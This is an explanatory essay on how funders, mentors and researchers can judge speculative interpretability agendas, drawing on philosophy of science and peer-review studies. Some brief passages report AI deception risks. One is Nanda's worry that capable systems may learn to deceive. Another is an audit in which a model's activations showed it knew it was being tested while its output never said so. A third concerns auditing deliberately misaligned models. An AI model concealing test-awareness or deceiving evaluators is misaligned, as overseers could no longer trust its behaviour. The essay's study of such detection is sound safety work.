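# Judging speculative interpretability agendas before they have produced results

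## What a speculative interpretability agenda is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of its research agendas start from ambitious mathematics and need money, supervision and years of work well before anyone can tell whether they will succeed. Judging them that early requires some vocabulary, most of it from the field itself.

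### Inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets its weights, which are numbers that stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. A neuron computes one activation by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the results and usually applying one more simple operation.

Suppose a very small network receives three yes-or-no facts about a message: whether it mentions a dog, whether it mentions a price, and whether it is in French. The network must encode these facts in two neurons and then recover them. Training might produce the following weights. A dog adds 1 to the first neuron and 0 to the second, a price adds −0.5 and 0.87, and French adds −0.5 and −0.87. Plotted as arrows, the three pairs are 120 degrees apart. To recover each fact, the network multiplies the two activations by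 that fact's two weights, adds the products and sets any negative total to zero. A message that only mentions a price then scores 1 for price and 0 for the other two facts, which is correct. A message that mentions a dog and a price scores 0.5 for each. A French message about the price of a dog adds up to (0, 0), so the network recovers none of the three facts.

Each of the three facts is a feature, meaning a property of the input that researchers think a network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. The second neuron's activation changes for both prices and French, so looking at that neuron alone can mislead. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks, like the small one, store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. This works as long as few features occur together.

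The dog-and-price network is also a toy model, a small network or artificial task built so that researchers know the right answer beforehand. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* used networks of this kind, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) compares them to model organisms in biology. Nobody knows the right answer beforehand for a large language model, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in such models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the paper version of Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the theory useful in practice but little tested.

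Cammarata poses a sharper challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the company Goodfire. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of the apparent muddle on flaws in that model's architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the argument to language models, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

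### What the field is for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design a network's training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms. The paper counts a mechanism as understood only if knowing it lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal such as controlling the network. To reverse engineer a network, researchers break it into parts, guess what each part does and test the guesses. The mechanisms they find can be strange. One small network did addition on a clock face with Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into waves, and researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it.

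People who worry about AI risk have their own reason to want this. Neel Nanda, who was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that it may be hard to tell whether a very capable system behaves well because it is aligned or because it has learned to deceive. Tests of outward behaviour are limited here because, as Barez and colleagues note, they can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Nanda saw the possible benefits of interpretability as a matter of degree. He thought it would be "reasonably useful" if a large team could check one system for bad aims in two years, and much more useful if the check took a day.

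Some results have begun to appear. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in words. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested, but its written output never mentioned this. AI agents using the tool also beat the baselines on a benchmark for auditing deliberately misaligned models. A baseline is the simplest existing method for the same task, and a new method has to improve on it to be worth using. If a sophisticated detector catches 90% of lies and simply asking the model catches 92%, the detector has not yet improved on the baseline.

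### Agendas, papers, methods and fields

An agenda is a multi-year research programme with a central idea, a sequence of steps and a claimed payoff. Barez and colleagues define an "orientation" in nearly the same way, as a coherent research programme with its own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. They distinguish it from a method, which is a modular procedure that several orientations can use.

Sparse autoencoders illustrate how an agenda differs from a method, a paper and a field. The method is to train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* applies this method to one model. The agenda is the longer-term bet that such dictionaries will reveal enough about what large models compute to catch dangerous behaviour. The field is mechanistic interpretability, which also includes rival agendas.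 A judgment about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. If the agenda fails, the paper may still have described its features correctly, and the method may still be used as a routine tool.

The boundaries between agendas are often unclear in practice. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts the field into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page says an agenda may be held together by shared methods, shared aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas also vary widely in size. The entry on *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 full-time staff. Sparse coding, which includes work on sparse autoencoders, has 44 listed outputs for the year, compared with five for heuristic explanations and three for causal abstractions. These counts are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each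 entry and a reader found made-up titles in one entry.

An agenda is speculative when its central idea has little direct evidence yet and its success depends on several unproven steps. If an agenda needs five steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 17%. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agenda that completes only three steps may still produce something useful.

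What makes an agenda mathematically ambitious, on top of that, is a central idea that comes from a mathematical theory and needs the theory to hold, at least roughly, for networks that nobody designed to satisfy its assumptions. Often the theory itself is unfinished. The main examples are these:

| Agenda | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many signals from few measurements, to split activations into features |
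| Developmental interpretability | Use singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, to study how structure forms during training |
| Heuristic arguments | Derive formal but revisable estimates of a network's behaviour from its weights, and so predict when a new input will trigger something extreme |
| Causal abstractions | Match a network's internal variables to those of a simple algorithm, and so verify that the network carries that algorithm out |
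| Natural abstractions | Build a theory of how concepts form and when the concepts of two different systems translate into each other |

### Three decisions and two yardsticks

A funder decides whether to award money. Because it holds many grants at once, it can accept a high rate of failure if a few grants do very well. A mentor decides whether to accept a project, often a few months of work by someone junior, and so cares a good deal about whether that person can finish something and find out whether it is right. A researcher decides whether to spend years on an agenda. The researcher can't spread the risk across many agendas as a funder can, and some of the skills learned in those years may be of little use if the agenda fails.

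Anyone judging a speculative interpretability agenda needs to ask how tractable it is and how relevant it is to safety. Tractability is the likelihood that the available people, time and compute are enough to carry out and check the next steps. Safety relevance is how much success would help to find, prevent or rule out dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

Either can be present without the other. A team might want to explain completely how a tiny network sorts ten numbers. This project is very tractable, because training takes minutes on a laptop, the team can delete any part and watch what breaks, and a correct explanation will predict every mistake the network makes. But unless the team has some argument that the same techniques will work on systems capable of harm, nobody would learn anything about dangerous behaviour even if the project succeeded completely.

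Suppose a team proposes a theorem that gives an upper bound on how often any network will deceive its users, based on the network's weights. The theorem would clearly be relevant to safety, because a company could hold back any model whose bound was too high. But the team cannot define deception in terms of weights, has no small case in which to compute the bound, and would not recognise a wrong answer.

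Neither quality is fixed for a given idea. A step that two students cannot complete may be routine for a laboratory with more compute. A funder also has to weigh possible harm separately, because safety relevance does not cover it. Nanda told AXRP that the work was most likely to do harm by improving the understanding of networks, which might help companies build stronger ones. The interview's example was S4, a new architecture that may have drawn on an interpretability paper about induction heads, a simple mechanism that language models use to pick up patterns from earlier in a text.

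### Succeeded, stalled, abandoned

An agenda has succeeded when it delivers the payoff its proponents claimed, or enough of it that people outside the agenda rely on the result. It has stalled when people still work on it but remain unable to take the next step in their plan. It is abandoned when the people working on it have stopped and nobody has taken over.

People argue over these labels, partly because the claimed payoff is often broad. In 2021, Anthropic researchers hoped that reverse-engineering language models would let them explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Someone who counts explanations of past misbehaviour will judge such an agenda more favourably than someone who waits for a correct forecast.

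People also disagree about whose departure from an agenda counts. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could work on directly, with empirical feedback. A year later Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had made a similar move, from a long-term agenda of full understanding to uses within 6 to 18 months. The old agenda is at least no longer central for those two teams. Yet Barez and colleagues still listed ambitious interpretability as an active programme in November 2026, and Cammarata thinks its prospects are far better than they had seemed.

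A team's decision to leave an agenda is also not a finding against it. Lindsey concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but also gives urgency as a reason for leaving. He argues that monitors that look inside models are needed now because recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A team with different duties might have seen the same technical results and continued.

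A lack of publications is even harder to interpret. The Arb reviewers keep a "Graveyard" for agendas they know to be inactive and a separate list of groups that are active but published nothing that year. To tell the two apart, they often had to ask the people involved.

### Hindsight and the missing proposals

Knowing how an agenda turned out makes the evidence available at the time look clearer than it was. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, itself a mathematically ambitious proposal, presents the development of sparse autoencoders as a model of how theory reaches practice. Researchers suspected superposition, studied it in a toy model, borrowed compressed sensing from applied mathematics, and arrived at a tool that finds interpretable features in real language models. In that order, each step seems to follow naturally from the last. A funder at the start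 would have seen an untested hypothesis, a very small network and a borrowed theory, with no sign of which other borrowed theories would fail.

The usual remedy is to fix the date of the decision and consider only what a person could have read by then, including arguments and evidence against the agenda. This remedy is imperfect because the historian still chooses which old documents to quote. Later findings can also change how the history is told. If Cammarata turns out to be right about superposition, the same events will show how an elegant theory misled a field for a long time.

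Leaving out proposals that nobody funded also distorts the record, and being careful about dates does not correct this. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals. Half have strong mathematics, half have a well-known leader, and the two traits are independent, so each of the four combinations has 25 proposals. The chance of success is 10% with neither trait, 20% with one and 30% with both. Across all 100 proposals, strong mathematics raises the average chance of success from 15% to 25%. Now suppose the funder rejects the 25 proposals with neither trait. Among the remaining 75, those with strong mathematics succeed 25% of the time and those without it 20%, because all of those without it have a well-known leader. Even a careful study of the funded proposals would therefore find an effect of 5 percentage points, half the true effect of 10.

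Funding is only one of the filters. The Arb reviewers use only public information. They try to include early and hard-to-explain work, but write that "in general we fail" and that they mostly capture problems someone can already write a paper about. They add that a researcher's absence from their list is not strong evidence against the work. An idea abandoned in a private document, or during a conversation with a sceptical mentor, leaves even less of a record than a rejected grant application.

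## Worth pursuing is not the same as likely to be true

A mentor who talks a student out of an idea may have excellent reasons to think it false, but those reasons do not settle whether the student should work on it. In 1980 the medical consensus was that excess acid, often due to stress, caused stomach ulcers. Treatments based on this theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren still began to investigate whether bacteria caused many ulcers, and their work eventually won a Nobel Prize. Fleisher (2022) argues in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that they were right to start even though the evidence then favoured acid.

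Fleisher's argument would be the same without the Nobel Prize, which makes almost any decision look wise in hindsight. It rests on a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in the 1970s between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means believing it, or at least believing it is the best one available, and requires evidence. Pursuing a theory means working on it, for instance by running experiments or answering objections. An idea is pursuit-worthy if it deserves work now, whether or not it deserves belief.

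### Reasons to work on an idea

Some good reasons to work on an idea are hardly evidence for it. Fleisher gives testability as an example. Most testable theories are false, so learning that a theory is testable barely raises the chance that it is true, but researchers will learn something from the test even if the theory fails. A close analogy with a better-understood subject can also be a reason to work on an idea, because it suggests predictions to check. Interpretability researchers drew such an analogy with compressed sensing, treating features as the signals and neurons as the measurements, but this did not show that real networks use superposition.

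Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* describes several other ways in which pursuit differs from belief. People can decide to work on an idea, but they can't simply decide to believe it. A laboratory can sensibly test ten incompatible hypotheses that nobody could consistently believe together. Scientists may work with a model they know to be false, such as one that treats the ocean as infinitely deep. An idea can also deserve work while it is still too vague to be true or false, as many speculative agendas are at first.

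More ambitious ideas are also less likely to be true. Newton's theory of gravity implies both Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so it cannot be more probable than those older laws taken together. Physicists preferred it because it explained more. By contrast, Cabrera recalls the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". That is almost certainly true, but too uninformative to be worth pursuing. The same goes for the claim that something in a network's weights affects its behaviour.

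The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. As Cabrera explains, Lakatos held that a programme is progressing as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and degenerating once it stops. In interpretability, a new fact might be how a network will behave on a kind of input that nobody has tried. An agenda that only explains behaviour researchers had already noticed would be degenerating. A funder can check for this before renewing a grant, but the test is much less useful for a first grant, because a new agenda has no record of predictions. It also doesn't settle when a researcher should leave, since Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it.

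*Science & Speculation* (Currie, 2021) defines speculation by its purpose, which is to be productive. A speculative hypothesis might open up a new area, give researchers something to design experiments around, show that something is possible, or connect existing bodies of knowledge. How much evidence it needs depends on which of these it is meant to do. One working toy model is enough to show that superposition is possible, but researchers who want to use superposition to connect findings about several large language models need evidence that it occurs in those models.

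Currie thinks speculation goes wrong when scientists present it as an established result, or when it only reinforces what they already believed. One of Currie's examples is a Smithsonian exhibit of a Tyrannosaurus fighting a Triceratops. The exhibit relied on a hypothesis that had appeared at conferences but not in peer-reviewed publications, and a critic complained that it mostly reflected how much people enjoy watching one-on-one combat. A researcher who expects to find human concepts inside a network, and labels whatever turns up accordingly, runs a similar risk.

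This affects which criticisms of an agenda are fair. In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) treat a pursuit as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and say that criticism arises when someone breaches those norms. By that standard, "your hypothesis is probably false" is a weak objection to a speculative agenda. Showing that the question already has an answer, or that the planned experiments could not answer it, would be more damaging.

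### String theory and trust without data

Physicists and philosophers have argued for decades about string theory, a mathematically ambitious programme that has almost no data. According to the theory, matter consists of tiny vibrating strings instead of point-like particles, and its supporters hope for a single theory of all the forces of nature, including gravity. A direct test would require energies far beyond those of any particle accelerator, and the theory is still incomplete.

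Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, believes that scientists can have good grounds to trust a theory that lacks empirical confirmation. He gives three arguments in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017): physicists have searched hard for alternatives and found none, earlier theories of the same kind have tended to turn out right, and the theory unexpectedly explained problems other than the one it was developed to solve.

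According to the argument about alternatives, a failed search for rival theories supports the known theory because it suggests that few rivals exist. Suppose that either two or ten theories could fit the data, with even odds, and that the known theory is as likely to be right as each of the others. Its chance of being right is then 30%. Suppose also that decades of searching would find no alternative 50% of the time if one existed, and 5% of the time if nine existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance that only two theories fit rises to 91%, and the known theory's chance rises to 46%. But if nobody had seriously searched, finding nothing would be equally likely in both cases, and the known theory's chance would stay at 30%.

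Dawid concedes that no argument of this kind has ever settled a question in any science, and that each counts for little unless it is combined with another. Dawid also excludes elegance and gut feeling, because nobody can measure them and no observation about the world links them to success, and doubts that leading to new mathematics makes a theory more likely to be right. A 19th-century mathematician might have found spaces with many dimensions fruitful because they went beyond anything physically realistic. Even Dawid therefore offers little support to a funder who is impressed by the beauty of an agenda's mathematics.

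Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* (2015) reports that the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk accused string theorists, among others, of "moving the goalposts" of science. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accepts that scientists have always needed arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but objects to blurring the distinction between this preliminary appraisal and an empirical test. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival approach, also say that their theory has no alternatives, because they start from different assumptions. String theorists had predicted black holes at the CERN laboratory and new "supersymmetric" particles, but neither appeared. Woit, in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, criticizes Dawid's main success story, the Higgs boson. Physicists already had overwhelming experimental evidence for the theory that predicted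 the boson before it was discovered, so the example is little help in judging theories with no such evidence.

Cabrera thinks both sides confuse believing a theory with pursuing it. Dawid's arguments are poor reasons to believe string theory but reasonable ones to keep working on it. If a theory is the only serious candidate for explaining something, pursuing it makes sense even if it will probably fail. Dawid acknowledges in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that many string theorists now defend their work in these terms.

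Dawid still resists the compromise, partly because the best reason to commit to a theory is that it is likely to be right, and partly because fundamental physics aims to learn about the world. A well-founded probability is therefore valuable in itself, even if the theory is never tested. Dawid contrasts this with medicine, where researchers assess an approach mainly to decide whether to work on it, and the goal is a cure that works. Interpretability research for AI safety is much closer to medicine. A theory of networks with a 40% chance of being correct protects nobody until someone turns it into a method that works.

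The comparison with physics also fails on access to experiments. String theorists lack data because the experiments are out of reach, and even now their progress is indirect. King's College London's *String theory finally testable with power of AI* (2026) reports a calculation of which versions of the theory would survive if physicists detected a particle called the axion, which they have not done. An interpretability researcher can train a small network today and look inside it. The final payoff, such as catching deception in a system more capable than any that exists, may not be testable yet, but some of the early steps usually are. If an agenda has gone years without testing any of them, its lack of results is harder to excuse than string theory's.

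### The argument for long shots

A funder can expect an agenda to fail and still have good reason to pay for it. The usual argument uses expected value, which is the payoff of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. If a project costs 3 and has a 20% chance of returning 30, its expected return is 6, and its expected value after costs is 3. Anyone who defends a speculative agenda in this way needs five premises:

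1. Success would be worth a great deal.
2. The chance of success is small but not negligible.
3. The extra money or work would raise that chance.
4. The funder should care about the average result over many bets, and so should tolerate frequent failure.
5. No other use of the same money and people has a higher expected value.

In an online exchange about an interpretability agenda, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called highly ambitious bottom-up interpretability a decent bet overall but unlikely to succeed. This approach tries to explain a network starting from its smallest parts. Greenblatt put the chance of full success at about 5% before AI massively speeds up the research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes humans obsolete. Full success meant knowing how to do all the work of interpreting a network once powerful AIs exist, even if nobody had done it yet.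 Greenblatt also saw some chance of smaller contributions along the way.

Those percentages support only the premise about the chance of success. They also describe the whole effort, so a new team cannot claim all of the 5%. If its work would raise the chance from 5% to 5.1%, the figure to multiply by the payoff is a tenth of a percentage point. The payoff is often vague, and people disagree about whether an agenda must name its safety use in advance.

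One objection is that people invent the probabilities. The project that costs 3 and returns 30 would break even at Greenblatt's higher figure of 10%, but lose 1.5 on average at the lower one. No experiment can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for something that will happen once at most. A funder can instead work out how likely success would have to be for the grant to make sense. A rough guess may be good enough if the answer is 0.1%, but the funder has to look much harder if it is 10%. Even a funder who refuses to give a number is acting as if the chance were below 10% when they turn down the project in this example on expected value.

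Very large payoffs cause a different problem. If someone values the survival of humanity at a trillion, an agenda with a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth a million, and so is almost any other agenda with some link to human survival, however far-fetched. The argument then no longer helps anyone choose. It is still somewhat useful for comparing agendas that could prevent the same catastrophe, because the value of preventing it cancels out and a funder only has to ask which agenda reduces the risk more for the same cost.

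That comparison matters because an agenda with a positive expected value can still do harm by drawing people away from better work. Much of the dispute over string theory was about this. Cabrera points out that the physicist Lee Smolin, one of the theory's best-known critics, agrees that it is worth pursuing. Smolin objects that it gets too much attention and thinks physicists should develop other approaches. Woit similarly opposes an exclusive focus on string theory, according to *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-empirical Physics*. Greenblatt had a related worry that bottom-up interpretability was a massive field and that many people seemed to think its empirical results were much further along than they were. People who overestimate an agenda's progress are more likely to join it when they could do more good elsewhere.

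### Paying for a test first

A funder can pay for a short scoping study first, then fund the project that costs 3 only if the agenda passes. Suppose the 20% is the chance that the agenda is viable. Suppose also that the study costs 0.15, and that 80% of viable agendas and 30% of unviable ones pass it.

The probability that the agenda is viable and passes is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. The probability that it is unviable and passes is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The funder therefore pays for the follow-up 40% of the time and gets the return of 30 only 16% of the time. The expected value is 0.16 × 30 − 0.4 × 3 − 0.15 = 3.45, compared with 3 for funding the agenda without testing it first.

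A more lenient study changes the result:

| What the funder does | Chance of paying for the follow-up | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Funds the follow-up blind | 100% | 3.00 |
| Uses a study that 30% of unviable agendas pass | 40% | 3.45 |
| Uses a study that 60% of unviable agendas pass | 64% | 2.73 |
| Uses a study that every agenda passes | 100% | 2.85 |

The study that 60% of unviable agendas pass is worse than no study, and slightly worse than one that every agenda passes. An agenda that fails it still has an 11% chance of being viable, just above the break-even point of 10%. The funder would do better to pay for the follow-up anyway, and the 0.15 spent on the study would then be wasted. An agenda that fails the stricter study has less than a 7% chance of being viable, so stopping is the right decision.

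A cheap test is therefore worth paying for only if an agenda can fail it and failing would change what the funder does next. In this example, the study has to reject at least 51% of unviable agendas to be better than funding agendas without it. Developmental interpretability had a six-month scoping grant. The value of such a grant depends heavily on whether anyone wrote down beforehand what result would count against continuing, because otherwise almost any six months of work by capable people will produce something that looks encouraging.

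The example also assumes that a funder assesses viability only once. Penn and Bauer recommend adjusting support over time instead of judging a project's worth in a single decision. A funder who follows this advice needs each stage to have a possible result that could end support, or funding for the later stages becomes automatic.

### Spreading people across ideas

It can make sense for some researchers in a field to pursue an idea even when it would be strange for all of them to do so. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines European chemists on 23 April 1787, when the evidence favours the phlogiston theory of burning by 51 to 49. At noon Antoine Lavoisier does an important experiment, and the evidence now favours the new chemistry by the same margin. If every chemist works on whichever theory is ahead, the whole profession changes sides almost at once. Kitcher thinks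 the community would do better if some chemists stayed with the theory that had just fallen behind. His real cases include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents, yet a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea.

Kitcher also gives a mathematical model. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance with unlimited people and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose 20 researchers are choosing between two methods for solving the same problem. The value of *p* is 60% for one method and 30% for the other, *k* is 0.2 for both, and at most one method can work. If all 20 use the better method, the chance that someone solves the problem is 58.9%. If 12 use the better method and eight use the other, it rises to 78.5%. Splitting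 the group helps because the twentieth person on the better method would add only about a quarter of a percentage point, while the first person on the other method adds more than five.

Nobody in this example should believe that the less promising method will work, since its chance is at most 30%, but the field should still put eight people on it. This doesn't justify backing every unlikely idea. In Kitcher's model, a field of *N* people should split only if the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two methods' values of *p* is less than *kN*. If the less promising method had a *p* of 1%, all 20 researchers should use the better one. If there were only three researchers, they should all use the better method even if the other had a *p* of 30%. Splitting can also be a mistake if a method makes little progress until enough people work on it, because both groups may be too small.

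Self-interest can lead researchers to choose a programme they think is less likely to succeed than a more popular one. Science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this custom as a way of dividing resources among research programmes. Someone who joins a crowded programme has many competitors for that credit, so a less popular programme can be better for their career.

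The benefit of splitting effort across agendas also depends on the agendas failing for different reasons. Five interpretability agendas may have different leaders and mathematics but all assume that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If that assumption is wrong, all five could fail together, so backing all of them would reduce the field's risk much less than it appears to.

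## How well experts predict which research will succeed

Any calculation about long shots depends on someone being able to tell a 20% chance of success from a 2% chance. Nobody has measured how well people do this for interpretability agendas, because there are too few of them and they are too recent. The best evidence comes from medicine, where funders have kept reviewers' scores for decades and researchers can look up what each grant produced.

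### Review scores and later results

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists score grant applications. Each application then gets a percentile rank against others the same committee has reviewed, with 0 the best. The largest dataset on these scores covers more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

The first analysis of these data, in 2015, found that the committees' scores had some predictive value. Among applicants with similar fields, institutions, publication records and earlier grants, a score that was worse by about 10 percentile points went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The difference was larger for rare successes, with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Since the analysis compared applicants with similar records, the committees cannot simply have been rewarding famous people.

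A year later, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

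The two analyses are compatible. In the reanalysis, a score 10 percentile points better went with nearly 100 more citations on average, but anyone who used the score to forecast a single grant's citations would typically have been wrong by about 600. The average difference is useful to a funder with thousands of grants, but a mentor with room for one student would hardly notice it.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify only the top 20% of applications, and the funder could then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. An interpretability funder, for example, might prioritize backing agendas that, if they failed, would fail for different reasons.

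These data are a limited guide to speculative agendas because citations measure attention, and an elegant theory can attract plenty of it for years before anyone finds out that it doesn't describe real networks. Both analyses also cover only funded grants, so they can't show how rejected applications would have turned out.

### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers can also study reviewers before results are in by checking whether the reviewers agree with each other. If two experts' scores for the same proposals are unrelated, both sets of scores cannot be good measures of quality.

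Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed from one another in how they did this.

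Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero* why this result doesn't prove that peer review is arbitrary, although other writers have cited it as proof. NIH had funded all 25 applications, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Reliability, the usual measure of agreement, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Suppose that quality has a variance of 4 across all applications and that reviewers' errors add a variance of 2. Reliability is then 4/6, or 0.67. Among the best applications, quality might have a variance of only 0.2. Reliability would then fall to 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, even though the reviewers are just as accurate.

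Erosheva and colleagues then examined two sets of real reviews, one of 72 applications and the other of 2,076, that included weak applications as well as strong ones. They estimated reliability at above 0.6 in both. Reviewers can therefore separate weak proposals from strong ones, but have great trouble ranking the strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers made the same funding judgment on 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but on only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

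One remedy is to average the scores of more reviewers. If a single reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* scores has reliability *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A typical value of *r* is about 0.25, so three reviewers reach 0.5 and nine reach 0.75, which researchers commonly treat as good. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others, which a funder could correct for. Most of it was specific to the application. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

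A funder of developmental interpretability would struggle to find nine suitable reviewers. Most people who know both singular learning theory and neural networks well enough probably work on the agenda, or with someone who does.

### New ideas and close experts

Extra reviewers also help only if they make different mistakes. If they all mark down unfamiliar ideas, so will their average.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this at a US medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and recruited 142 researchers to score them from 1 to 10. Each researcher scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals without seeing the applicants' names, for a total of 2,130 scores. To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and the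 team counted how many pairs of those terms had never appeared together in the published literature.

The team knew enough about the applicants to adjust 689 of the scores for other differences between proposals. After adjustment, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the most conventional proposals, those with a little more novelty scored higher.

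That figure should be treated with some caution, because the team could not assign novelty at random. It adjusted for topic, length, the applicant's publications and much else. Without those adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. They did not compare the scores with how the research turned out, so the experiment gives some evidence that reviewers mark down very unusual ideas, but not that doing so is a mistake.

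The finding about expertise is firmer because the team assigned reviewers at random. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harsher because they notice more flaws. If a few specialists review a speculative agenda and a general panel reviews a familiar one, some of the gap in scores will come from the choice of reviewers.

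### Letting one person overrule the scores

An average score also hides disagreement. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 5 has the same average as one with 1, 5 and 9, but only the second has a reviewer who is excited about it. At ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds ambitious energy technology, programme directors can choose the second, and can also fund a proposal with a lower average than one they reject.

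*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with what ordinary peer review would have selected. Directors tended to favour proposals that divided the experts, and apparently also those that reviewers described as "creative". The chosen projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

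This is modest support for letting informed individuals take risks. It suggests that ARPA-E could back stranger ideas without obviously worse early results, but it would take much longer to find out whether those ideas led to more breakthroughs. Goldstein and Kearney disclose that Kearney is an investor with a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E funded. There is a similar hint in the NIH data. NIH officials occasionally funded applications with percentiles worse than 50, about 1% of all grants, and these did better than expected from their scores.

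### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

AI safety has one well-documented case of a funder asking outside experts to judge an ambitious mathematical agenda. In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did theoretical research on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning at length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess.

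The agenda under review, Agent Foundations, studied how an idealised reasoner should think and act. It was not interpretability, because it did not try to explain trained networks. Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or check. For example, someone might have to bet on the trillionth digit of a number before any computer has calculated it. The agenda still resembled speculative interpretability in that its mathematics was unfinished, its benefit to safety was several steps away, and very few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

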